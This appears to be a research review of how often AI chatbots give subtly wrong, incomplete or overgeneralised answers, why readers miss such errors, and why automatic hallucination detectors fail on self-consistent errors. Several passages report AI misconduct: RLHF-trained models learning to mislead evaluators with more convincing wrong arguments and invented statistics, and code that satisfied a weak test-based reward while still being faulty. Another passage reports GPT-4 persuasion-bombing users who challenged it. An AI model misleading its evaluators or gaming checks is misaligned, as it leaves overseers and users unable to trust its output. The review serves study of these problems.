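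One of the errors was easy to catch for anyone who follows British politics. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had succeeded him in July. Another error came from Gemini, which answered 12,210 when asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had apparently subtracted the July arrivals (2,316) from the total up to 1 August (14,526). The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August, which few readers would notice without the daily figures.

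Repeating the questions also revealed inconsistent answers, which a one-off test can't detect. Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and gave 2022 on others. According to Morris, right and wrong answers came in the same confident tone, which the 2024 definition counts as a missing sign of uncertainty. These examples don't establish how common this fault is, but asking the same question on many days would be a practical way to measure it.

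### Health answers

In an audit published in BMJ Open, two experts rated almost half of chatbots' health answers "problematic". For *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five areas: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that 30% of the 250 answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

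The questions explain part of this. Tiller and colleagues picked fields where misinformation is common and, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, designed prompts to push the chatbots towards it. One prompt asked which alternative therapies treat cancer better than chemotherapy, which assumes that some do. Others, such as "Are Covid-19 vaccines safe?", were worded neutrally. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, describes them all as clear evidence-based questions, and a reader of that headline would probably expect less adversarial questions.

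A test like this is still useful because people do ask loaded questions about their health. The 49.6% figure estimates how often chatbots answer such questions badly, so it isn't the chance that an ordinary health answer is bad. The models also date from February 2025, 14 months before the audit appeared.

LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports rates of 58% for Grok, 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. With 50 answers per chatbot, the other two, Gemini and DeepSeek, must have averaged about 44%. Overall quality didn't differ significantly between the five, although Grok gave highly problematic answers more often than expected by chance. Answers were best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

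The main drawback for studying careless speech is that "problematic" covers both inaccurate and incomplete answers. A reply that recommends a useless therapy and one that describes a real treatment without its limits could receive the same rating. The results on refusals and references are easier to interpret. The chatbots answered all but two of the 250 questions, and Meta AI declined both. The chatbots' references had a median completeness score of 40%.

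Rates have been lower for other medical questions. Draelos and colleagues, cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, tested four chatbots on questions from patients seeking medical advice. They rated between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of each chatbot's answers as problematic and between 5% and 13% as unsafe, so the rate depends heavily on which category is reported.

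### Summaries of research

Summaries are a good place to look for subtle errors, because a summary can stay close to its source and still claim more than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways of widening a conclusion:

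- Dropping the quantity or the group, so that a result about some participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- Moving from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens in general.
- Turning a finding into advice, so that "patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy" becomes a recommendation to use it.

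The clearest comparison uses 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one when the prompt asked only for a summary.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Increase over the abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 20 |
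| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 30 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 45 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 69 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 26 |

Prompting the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly made the problem worse. The count rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. They report that the models' summaries were nearly five times more likely to contain broad generalisations. This figure is an odds ratio (4.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70), which is easy to misread. If half of the experts' summaries contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, which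 is less than twice as many. Similarly, the paper reports a figure for Llama 3.3 of 39 times that for the original abstracts, but on the medical abstracts the counts went from 20 to 89. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original articles, which suggests that a short summary doesn't have to overgeneralise.

These figures count broader wording, which isn't always wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified the wider claim, and they accept that generalising is a normal part of science. A change from "reduced" to "reduces" would pass unnoticed in most newspapers, but omitting that a trial included only adults under 50 could affect a prescription. The measure counts both equally, so it probably overstates how often a summary would mislead someone in a way that matters.

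Even so, this is the best evidence that models often produce the sort of error Wachter and colleagues worry about. Such a summary may use only words from the source but leave out a qualifier. It is debatable whether this is a hallucination. It meets a strict definition because the source doesn't support the summary's claim, but a checker looking for invented names, dates or numbers would find nothing.

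### Do the cited sources support the claims?

A reference can fail because it doesn't exist or because it doesn't contain the claim. Anyone can discover that a source doesn't exist by searching for it, but checking whether a real source contains the claim requires reading it.

Medical studies have mostly counted references that don't exist. Earlier work, which Tiller and colleagues mention and LBC also reports, checked more than 500 citations from ChatGPT, ScholarGPT and DeepSeek. Only 32% were accurate, and almost half were at least partly fabricated. Newer models still fabricate references. The *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* used questions about rosacea, a skin condition, and found that 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's were fabricated.

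Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A model that cites nothing can't fabricate a citation, so it would do well on a count of fabricated references alone. But under the 2024 definition, missing references are also a deficiency. A missing reference is probably better for readers than a false one, because they can see that it's missing.

The EBU study comes closer to measuring support. Its sourcing criterion was whether the assistant's source backed up the claims in the answer, and the 31% also includes answers with no source. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that ChatGPT had filled an answer about Chinese exports with figures, most of which appeared in neither of its two sources. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations". When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from VRT but used only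 three. The rest included articles about first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps.

Two narrower figures from the same study measure faithfulness more directly. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. For example, ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war", when he had called them "a very stupid thing to do". The meaning is close enough that hardly anyone would check, but text in quotation marks should be the speaker's exact words.

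### Which deficiencies remain uncounted?

None of these studies set out to measure careless speech, so their categories fit the seven deficiencies only loosely.

| Deficiency | Closest measurement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy or invention | News: 20% of answers; wrist injury: 18% | Errors that the raters missed |
| Unrepresentative sources | Biased answers in the Polish study: 12% | Whether the sources cover the main schools of thought |
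| Incompleteness | Context in news answers: 14% | A separate figure for health answers |
| No sign of uncertainty | None; refusals are a weak substitute | How often a confident answer should have been hedged |
| No references | News: 42% of Gemini's answers; rosacea: 70% of questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether the answer needed a reference |
| References not based on the cited text | Rosacea: 10–58% of references fabricated in two models | Real references chosen without regard to their content |
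| Inaccurate summaries of sources | News: 15% of answers using a broadcaster's content; broad conclusions in research summaries | Whether the change would mislead a reader |

The lack of a figure for uncertainty is the most serious gap, because confident tone is a large part of Wachter and colleagues' argument. The EBU study didn't rate confidence, though it discusses overconfidence at length and gives examples. In one, Gemini told Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film, when two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station instead of eight days. The study did count refusals, which fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% (17 of 3,113 questions). But an assistant that rarely refuses may still hedge carefully, so the refusal rate doesn't show how often answers express uncertainty.

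Unrepresentative sources are almost as hard to find in the data. The EBU's context criterion covers missing perspectives as well as missing facts, so the number of one-sided answers can't be determined from the 14% rate for context. In one example, Copilot cited a Czech article about a radio debate between two opposing views of Chinese exports and reported only one of them. To measure this problem properly, researchers would need to list the main positions on a question beforehand and check which ones the answer draws on.

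### Can the two rates be compared?

The EBU's journalists judged the same answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and opinion, which allows a rough comparison. They found a significant issue in 45% of answers and a significant inaccuracy in 20%, so 25% had a significant issue but no significant inaccuracy. Checking only the facts would have missed that 25%, which is more than half of the answers with significant issues.

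However, this conclusion depends heavily on Gemini. Among the other three assistants, about 34% of answers had a significant issue, and around 20% had a significant inaccuracy. That leaves roughly 14% with only other kinds of significant issue, so a fact-checker would have caught most of these assistants' faulty answers.

Answers that are accurate and well sourced, but seriously short of context or muddled about opinion, are the sort of careless speech that least resembles hallucination. In the same data, they must have been less common than answers with significant inaccuracies. Since 45% of answers had some significant issue and 31% had a sourcing issue, at most 14% had a significant issue and acceptable sourcing, and some of those contained inaccuracies. This goes against the impression that misleading but true answers vastly outnumber false ones, at least when journalists judge news answers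 and count only significant faults.

The rates of hallucination and careless speech can't yet be compared exactly, because only some sourcing problems count as hallucination. If an assistant credits a claim to an article that doesn't contain it, many researchers would call that a hallucination because the answer is unfaithful to its source. If the assistant gives no link, hardly anyone would. The EBU's 31% figure includes both kinds of problem. Depending on how one divides that figure, the hallucination rate in these answers could range from about 20% to nearly 45%. Careless speech would reach at least 45%, or at least 81% if minor issues count. A better study would have the same raters label every atomic claim as true or false and as supported or unsupported, then separately judge what the whole answer left out.

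### Do newer models err less often but more convincingly?

Many people think newer models make fewer but more convincing errors. There is some evidence that they make fewer, though less than the headline figures suggest. On SimpleQA, for instance, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer wrong answers than o4-mini only because it declined to answer more often.

The BBC took part in two rounds of news testing about six months apart. The share of AI answers in its tests with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237). That drop is too large to attribute to chance, since the margin of error is about eight points if the answers are treated as independent. Accuracy improved much less, with the share of answers containing significant inaccuracies falling from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve in accuracy. The largest gains were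 in sourcing, context and separating opinion from fact, and a hallucination count would leave out most faults of these kinds.

It's unclear how much of this progress came from newer models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of some assistants between them. The second round's questions were also set further in advance, so they probably covered fewer developing stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. These changes could have made the results better or worse.

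Overgeneralisation, by contrast, seems to have become more common. Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and the results for the Llama and Claude families support this. In OpenAI's family, the number of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 34 to 50 and then 65, but fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. The comparison is also uneven, because the older models ran through a programming interface at a fixed setting for randomness, while most of the newer ones ran through their ordinary websites. The trend was real for some families up to March 2025, but all ten models are now at least a year and a half old, so it would be unwise to extend it to the models of late 2026.

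None of these studies directly supports the second half of the claim, that newer models' errors are more convincing, because none measured whether readers found those errors harder to spot. Even if errors have become more convincing on average, users may still encounter fewer convincing ones. Suppose an older model makes 20 errors in 100 answers, ten obvious and ten subtle, and a newer one makes eight, one obvious and seven subtle. The share of errors that are subtle has risen from 50% to 88%, but users now encounter seven subtle errors instead of ten. They would be worse off only if they had also become much less careful, or if the remaining errors did more harm.

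## Why do people miss these errors?

Readers usually check a claim because something about it looks wrong, and a subtle error gives them little reason to check. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that processing personal data requires explicit consent, which doesn't surprise readers who already assume it. The sentences around it are correct, and each one that a reader recognises as true makes the rest seem more reliable. The false sentence has the same confident tone as the true ones, so a reader who wants to verify something has to pick a claim at random or check them all.

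Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, one of them false, and a reader has time to check five. If she picks them at random, she has a 25% chance of finding the error. To raise that to 90%, she would have to check 18. If the false claim were an obvious one, such as that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, she would need only one check because she would know where to look. If the fault were instead an omission, all 20 claims could be true, and checking them would not reveal it.

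There is some evidence that models keep an even tone across easy and hard tasks. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence therefore varies less than their accuracy, which makes it a poor guide to which answers to doubt.

The example also assumes that the reader checks anything. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people use AI advice. It cites research showing that people in cooperative conversations seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

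### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues separate three outcomes that studies often conflate. *Skepticism* means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. *Verification* means comparing it with another source, which may not reveal the error. *Reliance* means letting the answer affect a decision. A patient might doubt the dose a chatbot gives, look it up on a website that repeats the mistake, and take that dose. Another might ignore the chatbot because she dislikes chatbots, without noticing an error.

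Two studies in their review show that people can doubt AI answers and still be influenced by them. Liu and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used them for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. Participants who relied on the chatbot too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task, and they sometimes accepted false information even when they hesitated over it. Spearing and colleagues (2025) lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but this didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

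The claim that careless speech is harder to detect is mainly about whether people doubt what they read and whether they verify it successfully. Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. When someone follows wrong advice in such a study, we often can't tell whether they missed the error or suspected it and went ahead anyway.

### How well can people judge an answer?

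People who don't know a subject are only slightly better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

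The researchers then measured how often a participant gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

These questions were harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. The researchers chose them to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants also had little relevant knowledge. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. The results apply to readers who have only the text to go by, which is common among people who ask a chatbot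 for help.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more persuasive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

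For the passage questions, the researchers tried two rewards, one modelled on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of users who compare chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
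| Passage questions, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate on the passage questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

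On the passage questions, a wrong choice was just as wrong after training as before, but the argument for it changed. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies harder to see. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the visible inconsistency had been helping evaluators detect the errors.

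But some of the newly convincing arguments contained fabrications. In one, the model invented statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the "statement and statistics" as a reason to agree. This experiment suggests that training can make hallucinations subtle, whereas Wachter and colleagues contrast hallucinations with subtle errors.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current chatbots. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (weights), and the programming reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests. That reward imitated the way evaluators check code, so the model had many ways to satisfy them with a faulty program. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

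### Errors that trained evaluators overlooked

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied which errors people fail to see. Three evaluators judged anonymised answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Ten questions were about real events, seven were about everyday problems, and six were designed to mislead the chatbots, many by asking about things that don't exist. Two analysts also judged the answers before reviewing the evaluators' comments.

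The evaluators often took length and number of references as signs of quality, and they seldom reported irrelevant material. One prompt was a request for help planning a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossoms, with mid-May as the only possible travel time. Le Chat suggested three blossom festivals outside those dates and mentioned only at the end that the blossoms would usually be over. The evaluators also confused the criteria, such as by marking an answer down for correctness when their complaint was about its depth.

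In another case, Gemini correctly said that a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education" didn't exist, then listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. Oliveira and colleagues consider the list misleading speculation, and none of the three evaluators reported it. It's debatable whether the evaluators missed an error, because a reader could reasonably find related information useful once Gemini had corrected the premise.

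The study suggests why people miss errors, but it gives no detection rate, and everyone involved belonged to the research team. Still, these were academics who knew the purpose of the exercise, and an ordinary user in a hurry would probably look less closely.

### Medical advice

Laypeople seem to have similar trouble with medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't tell AI answers from doctors' answers and rated the two about equally valid, trustworthy and complete. Even the low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' answers on average, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

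The wording and apparent completeness of the answers seem more likely to explain this misplaced trust than *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite signs that it is wrong. People who can't tell which answers came from a machine have little opportunity to defer to machines. Automation bias may add to the problem when people know they are using a chatbot, but measuring its effect would require showing them the same text under different labels.

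People can also make bad decisions when the model can produce the right answer on its own. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Those using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while the models alone did so in 94.9%. The assisted participants did no better than people using their usual resources. Much of the gap between the assisted participants and the models alone must come from how people and models exchanged information, so not all these failures should be counted as undetected errors.

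### What happens when users push back?

A user who doubts an answer may question the chatbot itself, which is a weak check. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group staff who used GPT-4 on a business problem. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 consultants tried to validate the output, and that the harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers.

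*Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when consultants tried to validate the model's output in conversation with it, the replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes included an overwhelming amount of unrequested data and analysis. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the whole sample at 244 consultants. If the 72 who tried to validate the output this way were part of that sample, they made up about 30% of it. Others may have checked the output elsewhere.

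The commentator Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. He also points out that people, too, defend their reasoning when asked to validate it. These are fair objections. A longer defence is only a fault if the original answer was wrong or the new arguments were bad, and both are hard to establish on an open-ended strategy question.

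When a user challenges a claim, a model may defend it, as it did with the consultants, or give way out of sycophancy, depending on the model and how the user phrases the challenge. In either case, the reply is poor evidence about the original claim, because a model can defend a false statement or abandon a true one. The consultants would have learned more by checking the figures outside the conversation.

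### Does expertise help?

Experts do catch errors, even plausible ones, particularly when they know what the text should contain. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one fabrication, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error is too few to show that experience made the difference.

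*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These errors may be easier to see than a language model's, because speech recognition probably produces more nonsensical words.

Blanchard and colleagues cite a field experiment, also with Boston Consulting Group staff, which suggests that even experts in a subject may struggle to identify the tasks that AI does badly. They also cite a survey of knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey can't show which caused which.

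### Time, length and references

Time pressure probably accounts for some of the errors in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take very roughly 15 minutes to read. Careful readers can answer these questions, since the correct answers came from groups of people working without a time limit. But the researchers didn't vary the evaluators' time limit, so we can't tell from this experiment how many more errors they would have caught with more time.

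The evidence on length is stronger because Steyvers and colleagues varied length directly. Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text gave no useful information, at least to people who couldn't evaluate the argument.

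References can help readers catch errors, but they can also mislead readers who don't open them. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

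A long list of irrelevant links could make an answer more convincing to someone who only counts them, as Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators sometimes seemed to do. Someone who opens a few would find the answer less convincing.

### Do rarer errors become harder to catch?

Mittelstadt and colleagues expected that people would stop questioning a system once it seemed reliable. This is plausible, but these experiments don't test it, because none of them varied the error rate to see how detection changed. Most also included far more errors than users normally encounter. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), for example, two-thirds of the answers contained fabrications. Participants also had to rate accuracy, which prompted them to think about errors in a way that ordinary use doesn't. Detection could well be worse in everyday use.

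A reader who checks less can still miss fewer errors if the answers have become more accurate. Suppose she checks five of the 20 claims in each answer, and each answer contains one error. She misses an average of 0.75 errors per answer. If the error rate halves and she stops checking, she misses 0.5. She would miss more errors than before only if the error rate had fallen by less than a quarter. She might still be worse off if she now acts on answers that she would previously have treated as suggestions.

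### Are subtle errors harder to detect than blatant ones?

Nahar and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions correctly, then produce two false versions of each answer, a minor one with subtle fabrications and a major one with substantial, noticeable ones. In one example, "white" in the correct answer became "pale violet hue" in the minor version and "a brilliant shade of neon green" in the major version, along with a claim that space agencies were keeping it secret.

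Each of 419 participants rated six genuine answers, six minor fabrications and six major ones on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Genuine answers averaged 3.99, minor fabrications 3.21 and major ones 2.43. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as detection, participants caught 29% of the minor fabrications and 53% of the major ones. A general warning about inaccuracies raised both detection rates but didn't narrow the gap between them.

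The 29% figure probably understates how many people noticed something wrong. A participant who spotted one false detail in a mostly correct answer could fairly rate it 4, "somewhat accurate", but would then count as having missed the error. This affects major fabrications much less, so the true gap may be narrower than 24 percentage points.

People also missed major fabrications nearly half the time, even when these involved secrets and neon colours. So untrained readers don't reliably notice "blatant" errors, at least on unfamiliar subjects.

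*Critical or Compliant* (2025) inserted reasoning errors into models' step-by-step explanations and found that some types were easier to detect than others. Readers might accept a missing step because they assume it was too obvious to mention. People who missed an error gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as the 3.23 for flawless reasoning, while those who found it gave 1.99. This difference probably arose both because trust made people less careful and because finding an error lowered their trust.

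Omissions are the errors most likely to be intrinsically hard to spot. *For the record* notes that a reviewer has to recognise what is missing, whereas an ordinary mistake is on the page to correct. But an omission may also go unnoticed because it matters little. The audit of discharge notes found six omissions in the AI drafts, and physicians writing without AI left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. The audit took this as a sign that the items weren't critical to safety.

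### Fabrications that nobody noticed

Some of the best-known AI errors are complete inventions that professionals failed to catch. By 14 May 2026, Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing fabricated citations. The lawyers had strong reasons to check, and searching for the case name would often have exposed the fabrication.

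Conventus Law, a legal publication, describes a published report by the accounting and consulting firm EY that cited an apparently nonexistent McKinsey report. Conventus Law suggests that a plausible claim credited to a prestigious but invented source can be the hardest kind of hallucination to detect. Wachter and colleagues take almost the opposite view.

These cases show that fabrications can be hard to notice, but they can't show that people miss them more often than subtler errors. It is easy to prove that a cited case doesn't exist once someone looks, so a fabrication is more likely to end up in a database. A filing that cites a real case and slightly overstates its holding may never attract attention.

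People's own reports have the same bias, because people can only describe how they recognised the errors they noticed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main way they identified them. One participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

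### Is the claim true by definition?

Nahar and colleagues designed minor fabrications so that readers wouldn't instantly identify them, then found that readers identified them less often. The experiment measured the size of the difference, but its direction was close to guaranteed. The claim that careless speech is harder to detect than hallucination has the same problem if "careless speech" simply means subtle errors and the comparison is with "obvious hallucinations", because obvious errors are by definition the ones people notice.

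The claim that careless speech is harder to detect than hallucination becomes testable if careless speech means all seven deficiencies in the 2024 definition, but it is then too broad. Some of these deficiencies, such as missing references, are easy to see. A plausible false date is both careless speech and a hallucination, so calling it careless speech doesn't make it harder to detect.

A fair test would classify errors by something other than how easily people notice them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) helps by treating incorrectness and plausibility as separate dimensions. Researchers could compare invented references, overgeneralisations and omissions in answers of the same length, with similar consequences for the reader. They could then record separately who doubted the answer, who checked it successfully and who relied on it. None of these experiments does all of this,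 so the table gives the results that seem most likely from the indirect evidence.

| Fault | Would a reader notice it? | Could a reader confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that contradicts common knowledge | Usually | Easily |
| No references | Yes, if they look for them | Immediately |
| A plausible but invented reference | Often not | Usually with a quick search |
| A real source that doesn't support the claim | Rarely | Only by reading the source |
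| A conclusion broader than the evidence | Rarely | By reading the source and judging its limits |
| Missing context | Rarely, without knowing the subject | Only by finding out what the answer left out |

On this view, an invented reference and a misleading omission can both look normal, and they differ mainly in how easily a suspicious reader can find them. A search can expose the reference in a minute, but finding the omission may take an expert or a lot of reading.

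## Why do automatic checkers miss these errors?

A program can check every claim in an answer, which few readers have time to do. But it has to compare the answer with something, such as the model's other answers, a set of documents or the model's internal activations. It misses an error when that comparison shows nothing unusual. In their survey, Alansari and Luqman sort detectors into five families and find that no single approach works well in all circumstances.

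Most studies report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct items a detector flags, matters just as much to anyone who acts on the flags.

### Comparing a model's answers with each other

If a model is guessing, it will probably guess differently next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure. They ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. The semantic entropy is then:

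SE = −Σ p log p

In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers spread evenly over five meanings give p = 0.2 for each group and an entropy of about 1.61. The three different dates that a model gave for Adam Kalai's birthday would give an entropy of about 1.10, so a checker would have good reason to flag them. But if all ten answers repeat the misconception that processing personal data requires explicit consent, they form one group, so p is 1 and the entropy is 0. A correct answer repeated ten times also has an entropy of 0, so the checker doesn't flag the misconception.

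Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They explicitly excluded errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data. Across 30 combinations of tasks and older open models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 or 0.70 for three alternatives.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much worse detectors do on errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the model's main answer. They tested detectors on these errors and on errors where the answers varied, using four open models and two sets of trivia and science questions.

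| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same kind of question | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The semantic entropy result is nearly true by definition, because entropy is zero when all the answers agree, and no correct answer can score lower. The other three rows are more informative because those detectors don't measure agreement and still did worse.

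Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Detectors that rely on disagreement would therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

Reasoning also seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same in both modes. On a set of 500 maths problems, two wrong answers by the smaller model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. The match rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons limited to problems that both modes often got wrong.

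Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Users would therefore see fewer errors, but comparing answers would be less likely to reveal the ones that remained. The problems were maths and multiple-choice questions, so the effect on ordinary factual answers could be smaller or larger.

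A commercial model's answers can also agree with each other and still often be wrong. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. He adds that the figure is approximate because the answers came from students' own runs, which didn't record the exact model version.

Two other papers report weak results for agreement on its own. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested only answers to which a model gave at least 95% probability. Agreement between repeated answers scored 0.535 for a Mistral model and 0.516 for a Qwen model, barely better than chance. The spread of probabilities in the model's final layer scored higher, at 0.686 and 0.732. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features scored 0.825.

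This family of detectors catches an error only if it changes from one answer to the next, regardless of how subtle it is. They would flag a small mistake in a date that varies each time but miss an invented court case that the model produces every time.

Semantic entropy could be more useful for detecting another deficiency, the lack of any sign of uncertainty, because it measures how much a model's answers vary. A checker could flag answers that have high entropy but no hedging, whether or not they are true.

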